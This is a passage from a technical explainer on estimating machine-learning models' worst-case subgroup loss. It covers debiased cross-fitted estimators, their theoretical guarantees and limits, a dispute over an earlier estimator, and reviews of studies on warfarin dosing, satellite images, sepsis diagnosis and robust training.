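When exactly a share $\alpha$ of the fold reaches the cutoff, the predicted risks cancel in the same way, and the corrected estimate is the average observed loss of the selected records. The regression then affects the estimate only through the choice of records. For the model with a uniform 5 percent error rate, the selected tenth has a predicted risk of 8.5 percent but an observed error rate of about 5 percent, so the correction removes the spurious 3.5 points.

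Rotating the folds is called cross-fitting. As in the search for the worst subgroup, the evaluator must not fit and check the regression on the same records. A single split is enough to prevent this, but then each record is used only for fitting or only for checking. With five folds, the evaluator uses every record to fit four regressions and to check the fifth.

For a confidence interval, the evaluator computes

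$$\hat\sigma_k^2=\frac1{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl((\hat\mu(Z)-\hat q)_+\bigr)+\mathrm{Var}_k\bigl(\hat\tau(Z)(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\bigr)$$

on each fold and averages the results to get $\hat\sigma^2$. The 95 percent interval is $\hat V\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat V$ is the average of the $\hat V_k$. The first variance reflects which patients happen to be in the sample, and the second reflects chance in their outcomes. For example, take 10,000 records and $\alpha=5$ percent, and suppose the worst group has an error rate of 20 percent and the cutoff is 15 percent. The interval is then about 20 percent plus or minus 3.5 points, the same precision as for the error rate of 500 patients from a group named in advance.

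### Why the correction removes the first-order error

An error is first-order if it is proportional to the regression's error and second-order if it is proportional to the square of that error. Halving a small regression error halves a first-order error and reduces a second-order error to a quarter.

The plug-in estimate has a first-order error. The true worst case $V_Z(\alpha)$ is the largest value of $E[w(Z)\mu(Z)]$ over all permitted weights, and the weights $\tau$ that attain it are $1/\alpha$ above the true cutoff $q$ and zero below it. Replacing $\mu$ with $\hat\mu$ changes this maximum in two ways: the risks that the weights multiply change, and so do the best weights. The change in the weights has no first-order effect, because the old weights were already the best, and near a maximum small adjustments make almost no difference. So to first order

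$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\mu)-V_Z(\alpha)\approx E\bigl[\tau(Z)\,(\hat\mu(Z)-\mu(Z))\bigr],$$

which is the regression's average error in the worst group.

The evaluator can't compute this average, because $\mu$ is unknown, but the observed losses estimate it. Among records with the same $Z$, the loss averages $\mu(Z)$. On records that played no part in fitting the regression, therefore,

$$E\bigl[\hat\tau(Z)(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\bigr]=E\bigl[\hat\tau(Z)(\mu(Z)-\hat\mu(Z))\bigr].$$

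This is the first-order error with the opposite sign, except that it uses the estimated weights $\hat\tau$ instead of $\tau$. Adding it cancels the first-order error and leaves only the effect of choosing the wrong records.

To see how large that effect is, suppose the cutoff selects exactly a share $\alpha$ of the population. The corrected estimate then has the expected value $E[\hat\tau\mu]$, ignoring the small effect of choosing $\eta$ on a finite fold. Since $\tau$ and $\hat\tau$ both average 1, subtracting the constant $q$ from the risk makes no difference, and the remaining error is

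$$V_Z(\alpha)-E[\hat\tau(Z)\mu(Z)]=E\bigl[(\tau(Z)-\hat\tau(Z))(\mu(Z)-q)\bigr].$$

Only records on the wrong side of the cutoff contribute. If no predicted risk is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the true risks of these records are within $2\varepsilon$ of $q$. There are few such records if $\varepsilon$ is small, and misplacing one of them costs little. With $f$ for the density of the true risk near the cutoff, the error is at most about

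$$\frac{4f\varepsilon^2}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 percent and each percentage point of risk near the cutoff contains 1 percent of the population, so that $f=1$. If predictions are off by at most half a point, the plug-in estimate can be off by at most half a point and the corrected one by at most 0.2 points. If predictions are off by at most a quarter of a point, these limits fall to 0.25 and 0.05 points. But if predictions can be off by 2 points, the last formula gives a limit of 3.2 points for the corrected estimate, which is larger than the plug-in estimate's limit of 2. Because the formula divides by $\alpha$, a second-order error can still be large for small groups.

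The estimated weights are among the permitted ones, so $E[\hat\tau\mu]$ cannot exceed the worst case. Apart from chance and errors in the cutoff, a poor regression can therefore only make the corrected estimate too low, whereas it can make the plug-in estimate too low or too high.

### The limit theorem and its conditions

The central limit theorem in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* justifies the confidence interval. As the number of records grows,

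$$\sqrt n\,\bigl(\hat V-V_Z(\alpha)\bigr)\;\to\;N\bigl(0,\mathrm{Var}(\psi)\bigr)$$

in distribution, where

$$\psi=q+\frac1\alpha(\mu(Z)-q)_+-V_Z(\alpha)+\tau(Z)\,(\ell-\mu(Z)).$$

The variance contains no term for the regression, so in large samples the estimate is as precise as if the true conditional risk were known, even though the regression may converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem has three main conditions. The loss must have a finite second moment, and its variance given $Z$ must be bounded, which always holds for zero-one loss. The errors in the predicted risks and in the cutoff must shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The conditional risk and every blend of the true and predicted risks must have a positive, bounded density at the cutoff.

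The second condition is demanding because it limits the largest error over all values of $Z$, not the average error. By the standard theory of nonparametric regression, no method can guarantee this rate with $d$ continuous attributes unless the conditional risk has more than $d$ derivatives. That much smoothness is plausible with one attribute, but nobody could check it with twenty. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since the calculation above suggests that errors need only shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which requires half as much smoothness. The published proof needs the errors to shrink faster than that because it uses a looser bound on the share of misplaced records.

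Subbaswamy and colleagues prove a theorem for a similar estimator under nearly the same conditions, and they explain what happens when those conditions fail. If the predicted risks never approach the true ones, the estimate may settle on a wrong value no matter how many records there are. If they approach too slowly, the estimate may still converge to the right value, but the confidence intervals may be wrong.

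The density condition fails when $Z$ is discrete. In the hospital example, the 12 percent of patients who are older and had a test all have a 15 percent risk, and at $\alpha=5$ percent the cutoff equals that value. If the regression predicts 11 percent for them, the plug-in estimate is 11 percent. All of them reach the cutoff and get a weight of 20, so the weights average 2.4 instead of 1. The correction multiplies the 4-point shortfall by 2.4, which raises the estimate to 20.6 percent, although no group of patients in the table has an error rate above 15 percent.

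Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a small random number to each predicted risk before choosing the cutoff. In the example, this selects a random 5 percent of the patients from the tied group, the weights average 1, and the estimate is 15 percent. If the random numbers lie between 0 and a small limit, the worst case changes by no more than that limit. They used a limit of 0.00001 in their analysis of a sepsis model, where the shifting variables only recorded which tests doctors had ordered.

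At $\alpha=18$ percent the same example violates the condition in another way. Nobody has a risk between 5 and 10 percent, so the density there is zero and any cutoff in that range is equally good. The condition can also fail when $Z$ is continuous. In the earlier regression example with a line of slope 1, the expected loss is 0.80 for every input to the right of zero, and at $\alpha=15$ percent the cutoff is exactly 0.80. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover a model that performs equally well everywhere, which is the best possible result of the test.

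*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* includes a simulation in which the true worst-case loss is known to be 0.647. The data have five normally distributed inputs, and the rule that determines the label reverses for the 5 percent of cases in which the first input is highest. That input is the only core attribute, and $\alpha$ is 30 percent. Over 40 repetitions at each sample size from 1,000 to 256,000, the estimates approached the true value. This is an easy case, with one attribute and a large subgroup. The notation indicates that the simulation used the plug-in estimate. If so, it shows that the regression works here but doesn't test the correction.

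### Two bounds for a finite sample

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* adds two bounds that hold for any sample size, because a limit theorem can't be used to determine how many records are enough. The bounds require the losses and predicted risks to lie between 0 and $B$. Let $\bar\mu$ be the best predictor of the loss in the class of functions that the regression searches, and let $\|\bar\mu-\mu\|$ be its root-mean-square distance from the true risk $\mu$. This distance is zero if the class contains $\mu$.

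For each fold, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, the first bound is

$$|\hat V_k-V_Z(\alpha)|\le\frac{CB}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac2\alpha\|\bar\mu-\mu\| .$$

The constant $C$ is unspecified, and $r$ measures the complexity of the regression class by how well functions close to $\bar\mu$ can fit random noise. For a class of VC dimension $v$, $r$ is of order $\frac vn\log\frac nv$. A richer class brings $\bar\mu$ closer to the true risk but raises $r$. For deep neural networks, $r$ is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

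The second bound replaces the complexity with the regression's measured performance. Let $\Delta(\mu')$ be the average squared difference between the loss and the prediction $\mu'(Z)$ on the fold set aside. With the same stated probability,

$$|\hat V_k-V_Z(\alpha)|\le\frac2\alpha\left(\sqrt{[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)]_+}+\|\bar\mu-\mu\|+CB\left(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}\right).$$

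The paper calls this bound "dimension-free" because the number of attributes and the size of the network do not appear in it. They affect it only through how well the regression predicts losses on new records, and a large network may predict them well even when its complexity $r$ is very high. A high-dimensional $Z$ is still difficult, because more attributes usually mean worse predictions, which make the first term larger.

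The last term, which is the easiest to check, is about $9.9\,CB$ with 10,000 records, five folds, $\alpha=5$ percent and $\delta=0.05$. The theorem holds with probability $1-3\delta$, so this $\delta$ gives only 85 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence in one fold, the term is about $10.5\,CB$. (The proof in the appendix ends with $1-5\delta$, which would raise it to $10.8\,CB$.) The proof also uses a factor of $\sqrt2$ at this point, so $C$ is at least 1.4 and the term is about 15 times the whole range of the loss. For an error rate, the bound allows an error of 1,500 percentage points. Because the term shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, reducing it to 100 points would take about 490 million records.

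The first term is also hard to keep small. To keep it below 5 percentage points at $\alpha=5$ percent, the difference $\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)$ would have to correspond to a root-mean-square error of about an eighth of a percentage point. The evaluator cannot observe $\Delta(\bar\mu)$, so the paper suggests replacing it with the smallest value that any function in the class attains on the fold. That value may be zero, because a large enough network can usually fit the fold perfectly. All of $\Delta(\hat\mu)$ then counts as regression error, including the randomness in individual outcomes. For a model with a 5 percent error rate, $\Delta(\hat\mu)$ is about 0.0475, which makes the first term about 870 percentage points.

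Neither bound reflects the benefit of the correction, because both are proportional to the regression's error rather than to its square. The proofs bound the error of the plug-in estimate and the size of the correction separately and add the two, so the correction makes these bounds larger. In practice, the evaluator has to rely on the interval from the limit theorem, such as the 3.5 points in the earlier example, and cannot confirm from the data that the conditions for that interval hold.

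### The dispute over an earlier estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues published a similar estimator in 2021, also based on the work of Jeong and Namkoong. Theirs allows some variables to stay fixed while others shift. If no variable stays fixed, it estimates the same worst case with the formula

$$\hat V'_k=\hat\eta+\frac1\alpha E_k(\hat\mu(Z)-\hat\eta)_++\frac1\alpha E_k\bigl[\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat\eta\}(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\bigr].$$

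The two estimators use the same correction but differ in the first part. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a cutoff $\hat\eta$ estimated on the other folds, while the later estimator optimizes $\eta$ on the held-out fold.

The expanded version of *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* argues that the earlier estimator is invalid because the cutoff is now also estimated, so a debiased estimator would have to correct for errors in the cutoff as well as in the predicted risks. The paper says that the earlier formula "does not appear debiased" and that the proof of its limit theorem is wrong. It notes, for example, that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivatives of optimal values, for a formula that contains no optimization.

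Differentiating the formula shows whether the objection holds. Keep the predicted risks at their true values and move only the cutoff. The residual $\ell-\mu(Z)$ averages zero among records with the same $Z$, so the correction has an expected value of zero at every cutoff and doesn't affect the derivative. What remains is

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha E(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\right\}=1-\frac{P(\mu(Z)\ge\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

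The true cutoff minimizes the expression in braces, so the derivative with respect to $\eta$ is zero there, which means that a share $\alpha$ of the population has a risk at or above the cutoff. A small error in the cutoff therefore has no first-order effect and needs no correction.

The same holds for errors in the predicted risks. If every $\mu(Z)$ changes by a small amount $g(Z)$, the first part of the formula changes by $\frac1\alpha E[\mathbf 1\{\mu(Z)\ge\eta\}g(Z)]$ and the correction changes by the opposite amount. Some records may also cross the cutoff, but this only changes which residuals enter the correction, and those residuals average zero. The earlier estimator is therefore debiased to first order in both quantities, and the main objection to it is mistaken.

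A direct calculation confirms this without derivatives. If $\hat p$ is the share of the population whose predicted risk reaches $\hat\eta$, the worst case exceeds the expected value of the earlier estimate by

$$(q-\hat\eta)\left(1-\frac{\hat p}{\alpha}\right)+\frac1\alpha E\bigl[(\mathbf 1\{\mu(Z)\ge q\}-\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat\eta\})(\mu(Z)-q)\bigr].$$

Both terms are second-order. The first is the error in the cutoff multiplied by the relative error in the share selected, and the second is the effect of misplaced records.

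In practice the two estimators should give nearly the same answer. If they use the same cutoff in the correction, the earlier estimate is higher only by the difference between the expression in braces at $\hat\eta$ and its minimum on the fold. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 percent but 5.5 percent of the fold reaches the cutoff, because the cutoff is half a percentage point too low. The estimates then differ by about 0.025 percentage points, far less than the sampling error.

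The remark about Danskin's theorem is fair, but the proof doesn't need that theorem, because ordinary differentiation gives the same result. The appendix by Subbaswamy and colleagues also treats the selection of records as changing gradually between the true and estimated versions, although each record is either in or out. This makes part of the argument imprecise away from the true values, but it doesn't affect the derivative at those values. The calculation here answers the criticism that the estimator is not debiased, but it doesn't check every other step of their theorem. Their paper predates the criticism.

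The earlier approach is also more general. When the distribution of some variables $F$ has to stay fixed, there is a separate cutoff $\eta(F)$ for each value of $F$. The derivative is still zero, because a share $\alpha$ of the records at each value of $F$ reaches the cutoff for that value. But the evaluator must now estimate the cutoff as a function of $F$, which might be a patient's age and sex, and the errors in that estimate must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate this function with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average.

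### When the regression misses the failing group

The corrected estimate is close to the average loss of the records the regression selects. If the regression ranks the wrong records highest, the estimate is accurate for those records rather than for the worst-case group.

In the running example, with $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the right answer is G's error rate, 20 percent. Suppose there are 10,000 records and the regression detects no relation between the loss and membership of G, so its ranking is unrelated to the model's errors. The selected tenth has an error rate of about 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3.6 to 6.4 percent. The interval accounts for chance in the selected records, but not for the regression selecting the wrong ones. If the regression selects half of G and fills the rest of the tenth with patients from outside G, the estimate is about 11.7 percent.

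A large correction means that the predicted risks are wrong for the selected group, but a small one does not rule out errors in other groups. If the regression predicts roughly 5 percent for everyone, and the selected patients do have an error rate of 5 percent, their residuals average about zero. Only the residuals in G would show the problem, and the evaluator would have to suspect G already to check them.

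Most regression methods penalize complicated fits to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this penalty can smooth over rare regions of high loss and make the worst case look better than it is, especially for small subgroups, unless the data set is large. Weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem if the data contain too little information. For example, if there are twenty independent yes-or-no attributes, each splitting the population in half, and a group is defined by the values of any three, there are 9,120 groups. In a test set of 240 records, each group has about 30 members. Even if the model's error rate were 5 percent in every group, about 30 groups would have 6 or more errors by chance. A regression on these records could not reliably distinguish those groups from one whose true error rate is 20 percent.

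*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* reports a sign of this problem in an experiment on classifying satellite photographs. The highest predicted risks were well below the highest observed losses, particularly for a network that was often confident when it was wrong. Part of this gap is expected, because a conditional risk averages over many outcomes and so varies less than individual losses. The paper nonetheless concludes that simple regressions may consistently underestimate the risk. It also says that the underestimate was greater for the models its method judged less robust, which "fortuitously" made the comparison between models cautious. If the regression had underestimated the risk mainly for the models judged more robust, it could have exaggerated the difference.

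The robustness threshold $\alpha^*$, which the paper calls a certificate, is more vulnerable to this problem than the worst-case loss is. The paper computes it from the plug-in estimate, without the correction, so a regression that ranks every record correctly can still give a misleading threshold. With an acceptable error rate of 10 percent, the true threshold in the running example is 25 percent. The table shows what happens when the regression moves the two groups' predicted risks closer together but leaves the average at 5 percent.

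| Predicted risk in G | Predicted risk elsewhere | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 3.3% | 25% |
| 12% | 4.2% | 13% |
| 9% | 4.6% | 0% |

According to the certificate in the last row, no subgroup of any size has an unacceptable error rate, but a tenth of the population has twice the acceptable rate.

The paper also proves a finite-sample bound for the threshold. The relative error is at most $\alpha$ times the plug-in estimate's error, divided by the average amount by which predicted risks exceed a cutoff. To use the bound, the evaluator needs a limit on the regression's error, but that error is unknown in this example. The bound is also weakest when the regression smooths too much, because flattening the high risks shrinks the denominator.

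Using the corrected estimate to find the threshold would help in both faulty cases, because the regression still ranks G highest. In the second row, for instance, the corrected worst-case error at the estimated threshold is close to 16 percent, well above the limit of 10 percent. This method would not help if the regression failed to rank G highest.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by trying several kinds of regression. A poor choice of records makes the corrected estimate too low on average, so a higher estimate from one method is evidence that the others missed a worse group. Taking the highest of many estimates would bring back the selection effect described for named groups, so the evaluator should choose the method on some of the records and report the estimate from the rest. Even if several regressions agree, there may be a worse group that none of them found.

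## What the method has shown on real data

To check a worst-case estimate, an evaluator needs records that were not used to produce it, preferably from a later period or another site. The table lists three studies that estimated the worst case for fixed models on real data, two of which had such records.

| Study | Evaluation data | What may shift | Warning | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
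| Warfarin doses | Patients from a data set of 4,788 | All recorded features | At $\alpha=5\%$, loss up to six times the average in all four models | None |
| Satellite images | 11,483 images from 2002–2013 | Place, year and cloud cover, with or without the label | Much higher worst-case loss for three networks than for the fourth | 22,108 images from 2016–2018; the fourth network did best |
| Sepsis diagnosis | 10,000 patients at one hospital | Test ordering, with demographics and disease status fixed | Lower accuracy where doctors test more widely | A second hospital; accuracy close to the estimate at $\alpha=39\%$ |

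The health-survey comparison described earlier also checked the models on data from later years, and the model with the lowest stability was the one whose accuracy fell.

### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors traditionally find it by trial and error. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* compares four models that predict the dose from demographics, genetic markers, medication history, existing conditions and the reason for treatment. The models are linear regression, ridge regression (which keeps the coefficients small), random forests and XGBoost (boosted decision trees). A research consortium had already found that a linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complicated ones.

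The researchers wanted to know whether the linear model, despite its good average performance, did poorly on some group of patients for whom a more flexible model would do better. They let $Z$ contain every recorded feature and used the squared error on the square root of the dose as the loss. The four models' worst-case losses stayed close together at every subgroup size, down to $\alpha=5$ percent. At that size the loss was as much as six times the average. At six times the average, the worst 5 percent of patients would account for about 30 percent of the total squared error, and their typical error would be about 2.4 times that of the whole population.

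With whole-record weights, chance alone could produce nearly the same factor. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every patient, the largest 5 percent of squared errors average 5.6 times the mean. The Warfarin figure is informative only because it comes from predicted risks. But with all the features in $Z$ and only a few thousand patients, scatter in the predictions may have inflated it. The error bars show variation over 50 random runs on the same data set, so they give little indication of how the result would change with new patients.

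The calculation picks a separate worst group for each model, so near-equal curves also don't show that the models do worst on the same people. One could check this by measuring each model's loss on the other models' worst groups. If the groups coincide, the cause may be that the recorded features don't determine those patients' doses, in which case no model trained on those features could do much better.

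The test therefore gave no reason to replace the linear model and raised a concern about all four models. Nobody tested that concern on data from patients from another source.

### Satellite images

The Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of satellite images that models sort into 62 categories of building and land use. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* uses it to test whether an evaluator with only older images could have chosen the model that does best on newer ones.

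Three of the four candidates were neural networks trained first on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and then on 76,863 satellite images. Two used the DenseNet-121 design, one with ordinary training and the other with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes features whose best use differs between places or periods. The third was a DPN-68 network. The fourth candidate started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The candidate's weights were a blend of 60 percent original CLIP and 40 percent a version trained further on the satellite images. CLIP dates from 2021 and the other designs are older, so the comparison doesn't show how current image models would perform.

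The loss was cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct category, so a confident mistake has a very high loss. The researchers used boosted trees to predict each network's loss from location, region, year and cloud cover, with cross-fitting on two halves of the older images.

| Network | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
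|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, the four networks had nearly the same accuracy. The DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP-based network had the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ shrank. Results on the later images matched the worst-case ranking. The CLIP-based network had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss, both overall and in Africa, where all four did worst. Its three-point lead in overall accuracy on the 22,108 later images is too large to be sampling error.

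The choice of attributes in $Z$ changed the worst-case losses but not which network was preferred. Adding the correct category to region and year raised the losses sharply, because some categories are much harder to recognize than others. The researchers also added a numerical encoding of the category names from CLIP's text model, so that similar categories would have similar values, but this made no significant difference.

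Reweighting can represent part of the later change. The number of African images showing single-unit and multi-unit housing rose greatly after 2016, and weights that depend on region and category can imitate this. But weights cannot produce images from 2016, so the worst-case loss on older images was not a guaranteed upper limit on the loss for later ones.

### How much the satellite comparison proves

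Before the researchers adjusted the CLIP-based network, its average loss on the older images was 1.6, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 for the other networks. An evaluator comparing average losses would have chosen it without any worst-case calculation. The researchers deliberately removed this advantage by raising its loss to match the worst of the other networks, to test whether an evaluator could still identify it using the worst-case measure.

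They did this by changing its temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and a lower one makes them more extreme, but neither changes which category comes first, so accuracy stays the same. The direction of the change affects the result. On the later images, the CLIP-based network's accuracy was 18 points lower in Africa than overall, yet its loss was only 0.24 higher. This suggests the researchers had made its probabilities more even.

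Making a classifier's predicted probabilities more even limits how high its loss on any image can go. A classifier that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of $\log 62$, about 4.13, on every image, so its worst-case loss would also be 4.13 at every $\alpha$. All three ImageNet-trained networks had higher losses than that in Africa, although they classified about a third of the images correctly and the equal-probability classifier would get fewer than 2 percent right.

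The same adjustment could have changed the ordinary DenseNet's result. If that network was overconfident, as the researchers concluded from its extreme losses, raising its temperature would first have lowered its average loss and then raised it again. At the temperature where the average returned to 2.78, the network would have had the same accuracy on both past and future images and the same average loss on the older images, but probably a much lower worst-case loss. Part of the gap between the networks may therefore reflect a difference in confidence, which developers can change in minutes, rather than in the ability to recognize buildings in new places.

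A fairer comparison would give each network the temperature that minimizes its own average loss, or use zero-one loss, which temperature doesn't affect. The researchers left a thorough study of zero-one loss to later work.

They did add two more comparisons, each pairing a different CLIP blend with an older ImageNet-trained network of similar accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Worst-case loss, $\alpha=10\%$ | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
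|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, 24% further trained | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
| CLIP-based, 27% further trained | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the network with the lower worst-case loss did better on the later images. But the size of the worst-case loss was a poor forecast of the later loss. For ResNet-18, the worst-case loss was 2.21 above the average loss, while the actual increase was 0.52. The worst case is an upper limit, and the later images need not be the worst ones. The measure also does not rank accuracy across the pairs. VGG-11 and the first CLIP blend had worst-case losses of 6.07 and 3.47 but the same later accuracy, 45 percent.

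A CLIP-based network won all three comparisons, and all three used the same later images, so they amount to one finding repeated with different competing models. The researchers included CLIP because others had already found it robust, including on FMoW. Simply choosing the CLIP-based network each time would have worked as well as comparing worst-case losses. The results fit the claim that worst-case loss contains information that the average lacks, but a convincing test would need many models, ranked before their later performance was known.

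### Sepsis diagnosis and a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues studied models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency departments. Their data covered 278,947 visits over four years to a hospital they call Hospital A, with 17 features describing vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The patient had sepsis in 2.1 percent of the visits. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation.

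Both models were random forests trained on the same data. The "classical" model was trained in the ordinary way, and the "robust" one with a method designed to keep predictions stable when doctors change which tests they order. Because the evaluation held disease status fixed, the worst group at any size had the same share of sepsis patients as the hospital overall.

Hospital B, in the same health network, had similar patients but ordered tests for 23 percent of them, compared with 11 percent at Hospital A. For each subgroup size, the researchers calculated the share of patients in the classical model's worst group who had a test. This share reached 23 percent at $\alpha=39$ percent, so they used the worst-case accuracy at that size as the prediction for Hospital B. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy was close to the prediction and well inside the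 95 percent confidence interval.

The estimate is closer to Hospital B's accuracy than the theory requires. At $\alpha=39$ percent no weight exceeds 2.6, and doubling test orders equally for all kinds of patient needs a weight of only about 2.1 on the tested patients. The ambiguity set therefore contains this simple change along with more harmful ones, so accuracy at Hospital B could have been well above the estimate without contradicting it. Accuracy may have been as low as it was because Hospital B's ordering pattern was unusually bad for the model, or because some other difference between the hospitals also lowered it, but we can't tell which from one hospital.

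The method also produced a warning that a doctor could use. The smaller the worst groups were, the weaker the correlation between having sepsis and being tested. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely than in hospitals that test selectively. This is probably because a test order at Hospital A reflects a doctor's suspicion, so the model can treat the order itself as a sign of disease. Where nearly everyone is tested, an order is only weak evidence of sepsis. The researchers also found that doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and judged the model safe over a wide range of ordering patterns.

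At Hospital A, the robust model had higher worst-case accuracy than the classical one, and the difference was statistically significant at group sizes of 10 percent and below. On its own worst groups, the classical model was still more accurate at every size than qSOFA, a simple score that clinicians use to detect deterioration. This is a demanding comparison because those groups were selected for the model's errors, not for qSOFA's.

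However, accuracy is a weak measure of safety here. A rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9 percent of patients. It would have the same accuracy in every worst group, because the share of patients with sepsis is held fixed, so it would appear perfectly stable while missing every case. Before calling a sepsis model safe, a reviewer would also want to know the worst-case share of missed cases. That is harder to estimate, because 10,000 patients include only about 210 with sepsis, and a worst group of 10 percent includes about 21.

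The check at Hospital B also covered only the classical model. It supports the estimate of how that model's accuracy would fall, but it doesn't test whether the robust model would have done better there.

### A tabular foundation model in 2026

Developers train a tabular foundation model on many tables. The user then supplies labeled records as context, and the model makes predictions for a new table without being trained on it from scratch. In October 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reported how one such model, TabPFN-3, performs on the known group where it does worst. The detailed results below come from simulated data.

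The simulated population had four groups, two of which each made up 45 percent of the training data and two 5 percent each. The test data contained all four equally. Averaged over 50 runs, accuracy was about 66 percent across all four groups and about 31 percent in the worst one. Attribute reweighting of the test data, with group membership as $Z$, would give the same worst-group figure at $\alpha=25$ percent. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, $\alpha$ would have to be 5 percent to guarantee that the calculation covered the smaller groups.

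The model's design helps explain the failure. For each new record, TabPFN distributes attention weights over the labeled context records, and the probability of a class is the total weight on records with that label. For records from the large groups, TabPFN put a median of 97 percent of the weight on records from the same group. For records from the small groups, it put only 23 percent there, so most of the prediction came from the labels of other groups.

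The researchers estimated several groups by clustering, then retrained a small component that controls these weights, 0.016 percent of the model's parameters, to reduce the model's loss in the worst group. The median weight that small-group records placed on their own group rose to 56 percent. On five tabular benchmarks, the retrained models had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the original, with similar average accuracy over the groups. This shows that a strong recent model can still have a weak subgroup, but the researchers needed the true group labels in the test data to find it, and a search over $Z$ would have to find such a group without them.

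### Digits, dogs and robust training

Much of the other evidence on real data comes from training. Duchi and Namkoong tested whether minimizing the worst-case loss helps a group that the training procedure cannot identify. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced up to 10 percent of them with typewritten digits. The training data did not mark which digits were typewritten. They then trained a linear classifier on features from LeNet, an early image network, to minimize the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball with whole-record weights. The table gives error rates on new typewritten digits, with ordinary training before the arrow and robust training at a radius of 50 after it.

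| Typewritten share in training | All digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 26.0% | 35.6% → 38.4% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% → 10.4% | 22.0% → 17.0% | 21.1% → 14.3% | 6.9% → 7.0% |
| 0.17% | 11.1% → 9.5% | 19.0% → 10.8% | 19.7% → 12.8% | 6.9% → 7.2% |
| 1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 10.7% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 8.0% | 4.9% → 3.5% |
| 1.67% | 5.1% → 3.8% | 9.4% → 4.1% | 6.6% → 5.9% | 4.6% → 3.5% |
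| 10% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.4% | 2.7% → 0.7% |

Robust training lowered the overall error on typewritten digits in every row, and the error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The gains were largest on difficult digits such as 9. But with no typewritten digits in the training data, the robust model made more errors on the digit 6 than the ordinary model did. It was also slightly worse on the easy digit 3 when typewritten digits were very rare.

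The formula that relates radius to group size makes this less surprising. A chi-square ball of radius 50 covers every group with a share of at least 1/101, or about 1 percent. If typewritten digits are 0.1 percent of the data, they can make up at most 32 percent of the reweighted data. If the data has none, reweighting can't add any, so any gain has to come from handwritten digits that are difficult in similar ways. For the digit 6, emphasizing those made the results worse.

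In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to distinguish 120 dog breeds, counting a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3 to 17 percent and overall accuracy from 28 to 38 percent. Trading average performance for performance on hard cases would not explain the overall gain. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that robust training acted as regularization, meaning that it kept the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The results were closer to that trade in a regression on crime rates in American communities, where robust training reduced the largest errors while the median error stayed about the same or rose slightly.

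### Word similarity and reoffending

Duchi and colleagues compared training with whole-record weights to training with attribute weights, using all the model's inputs as $Z$. In one task, the model predicted how similar people would judge two words to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirteen people had rated each pair of words. Their average rating is a good estimate of the pair's expected label, so the researchers could measure how far a model's predictions were from that average without fitting a second model.

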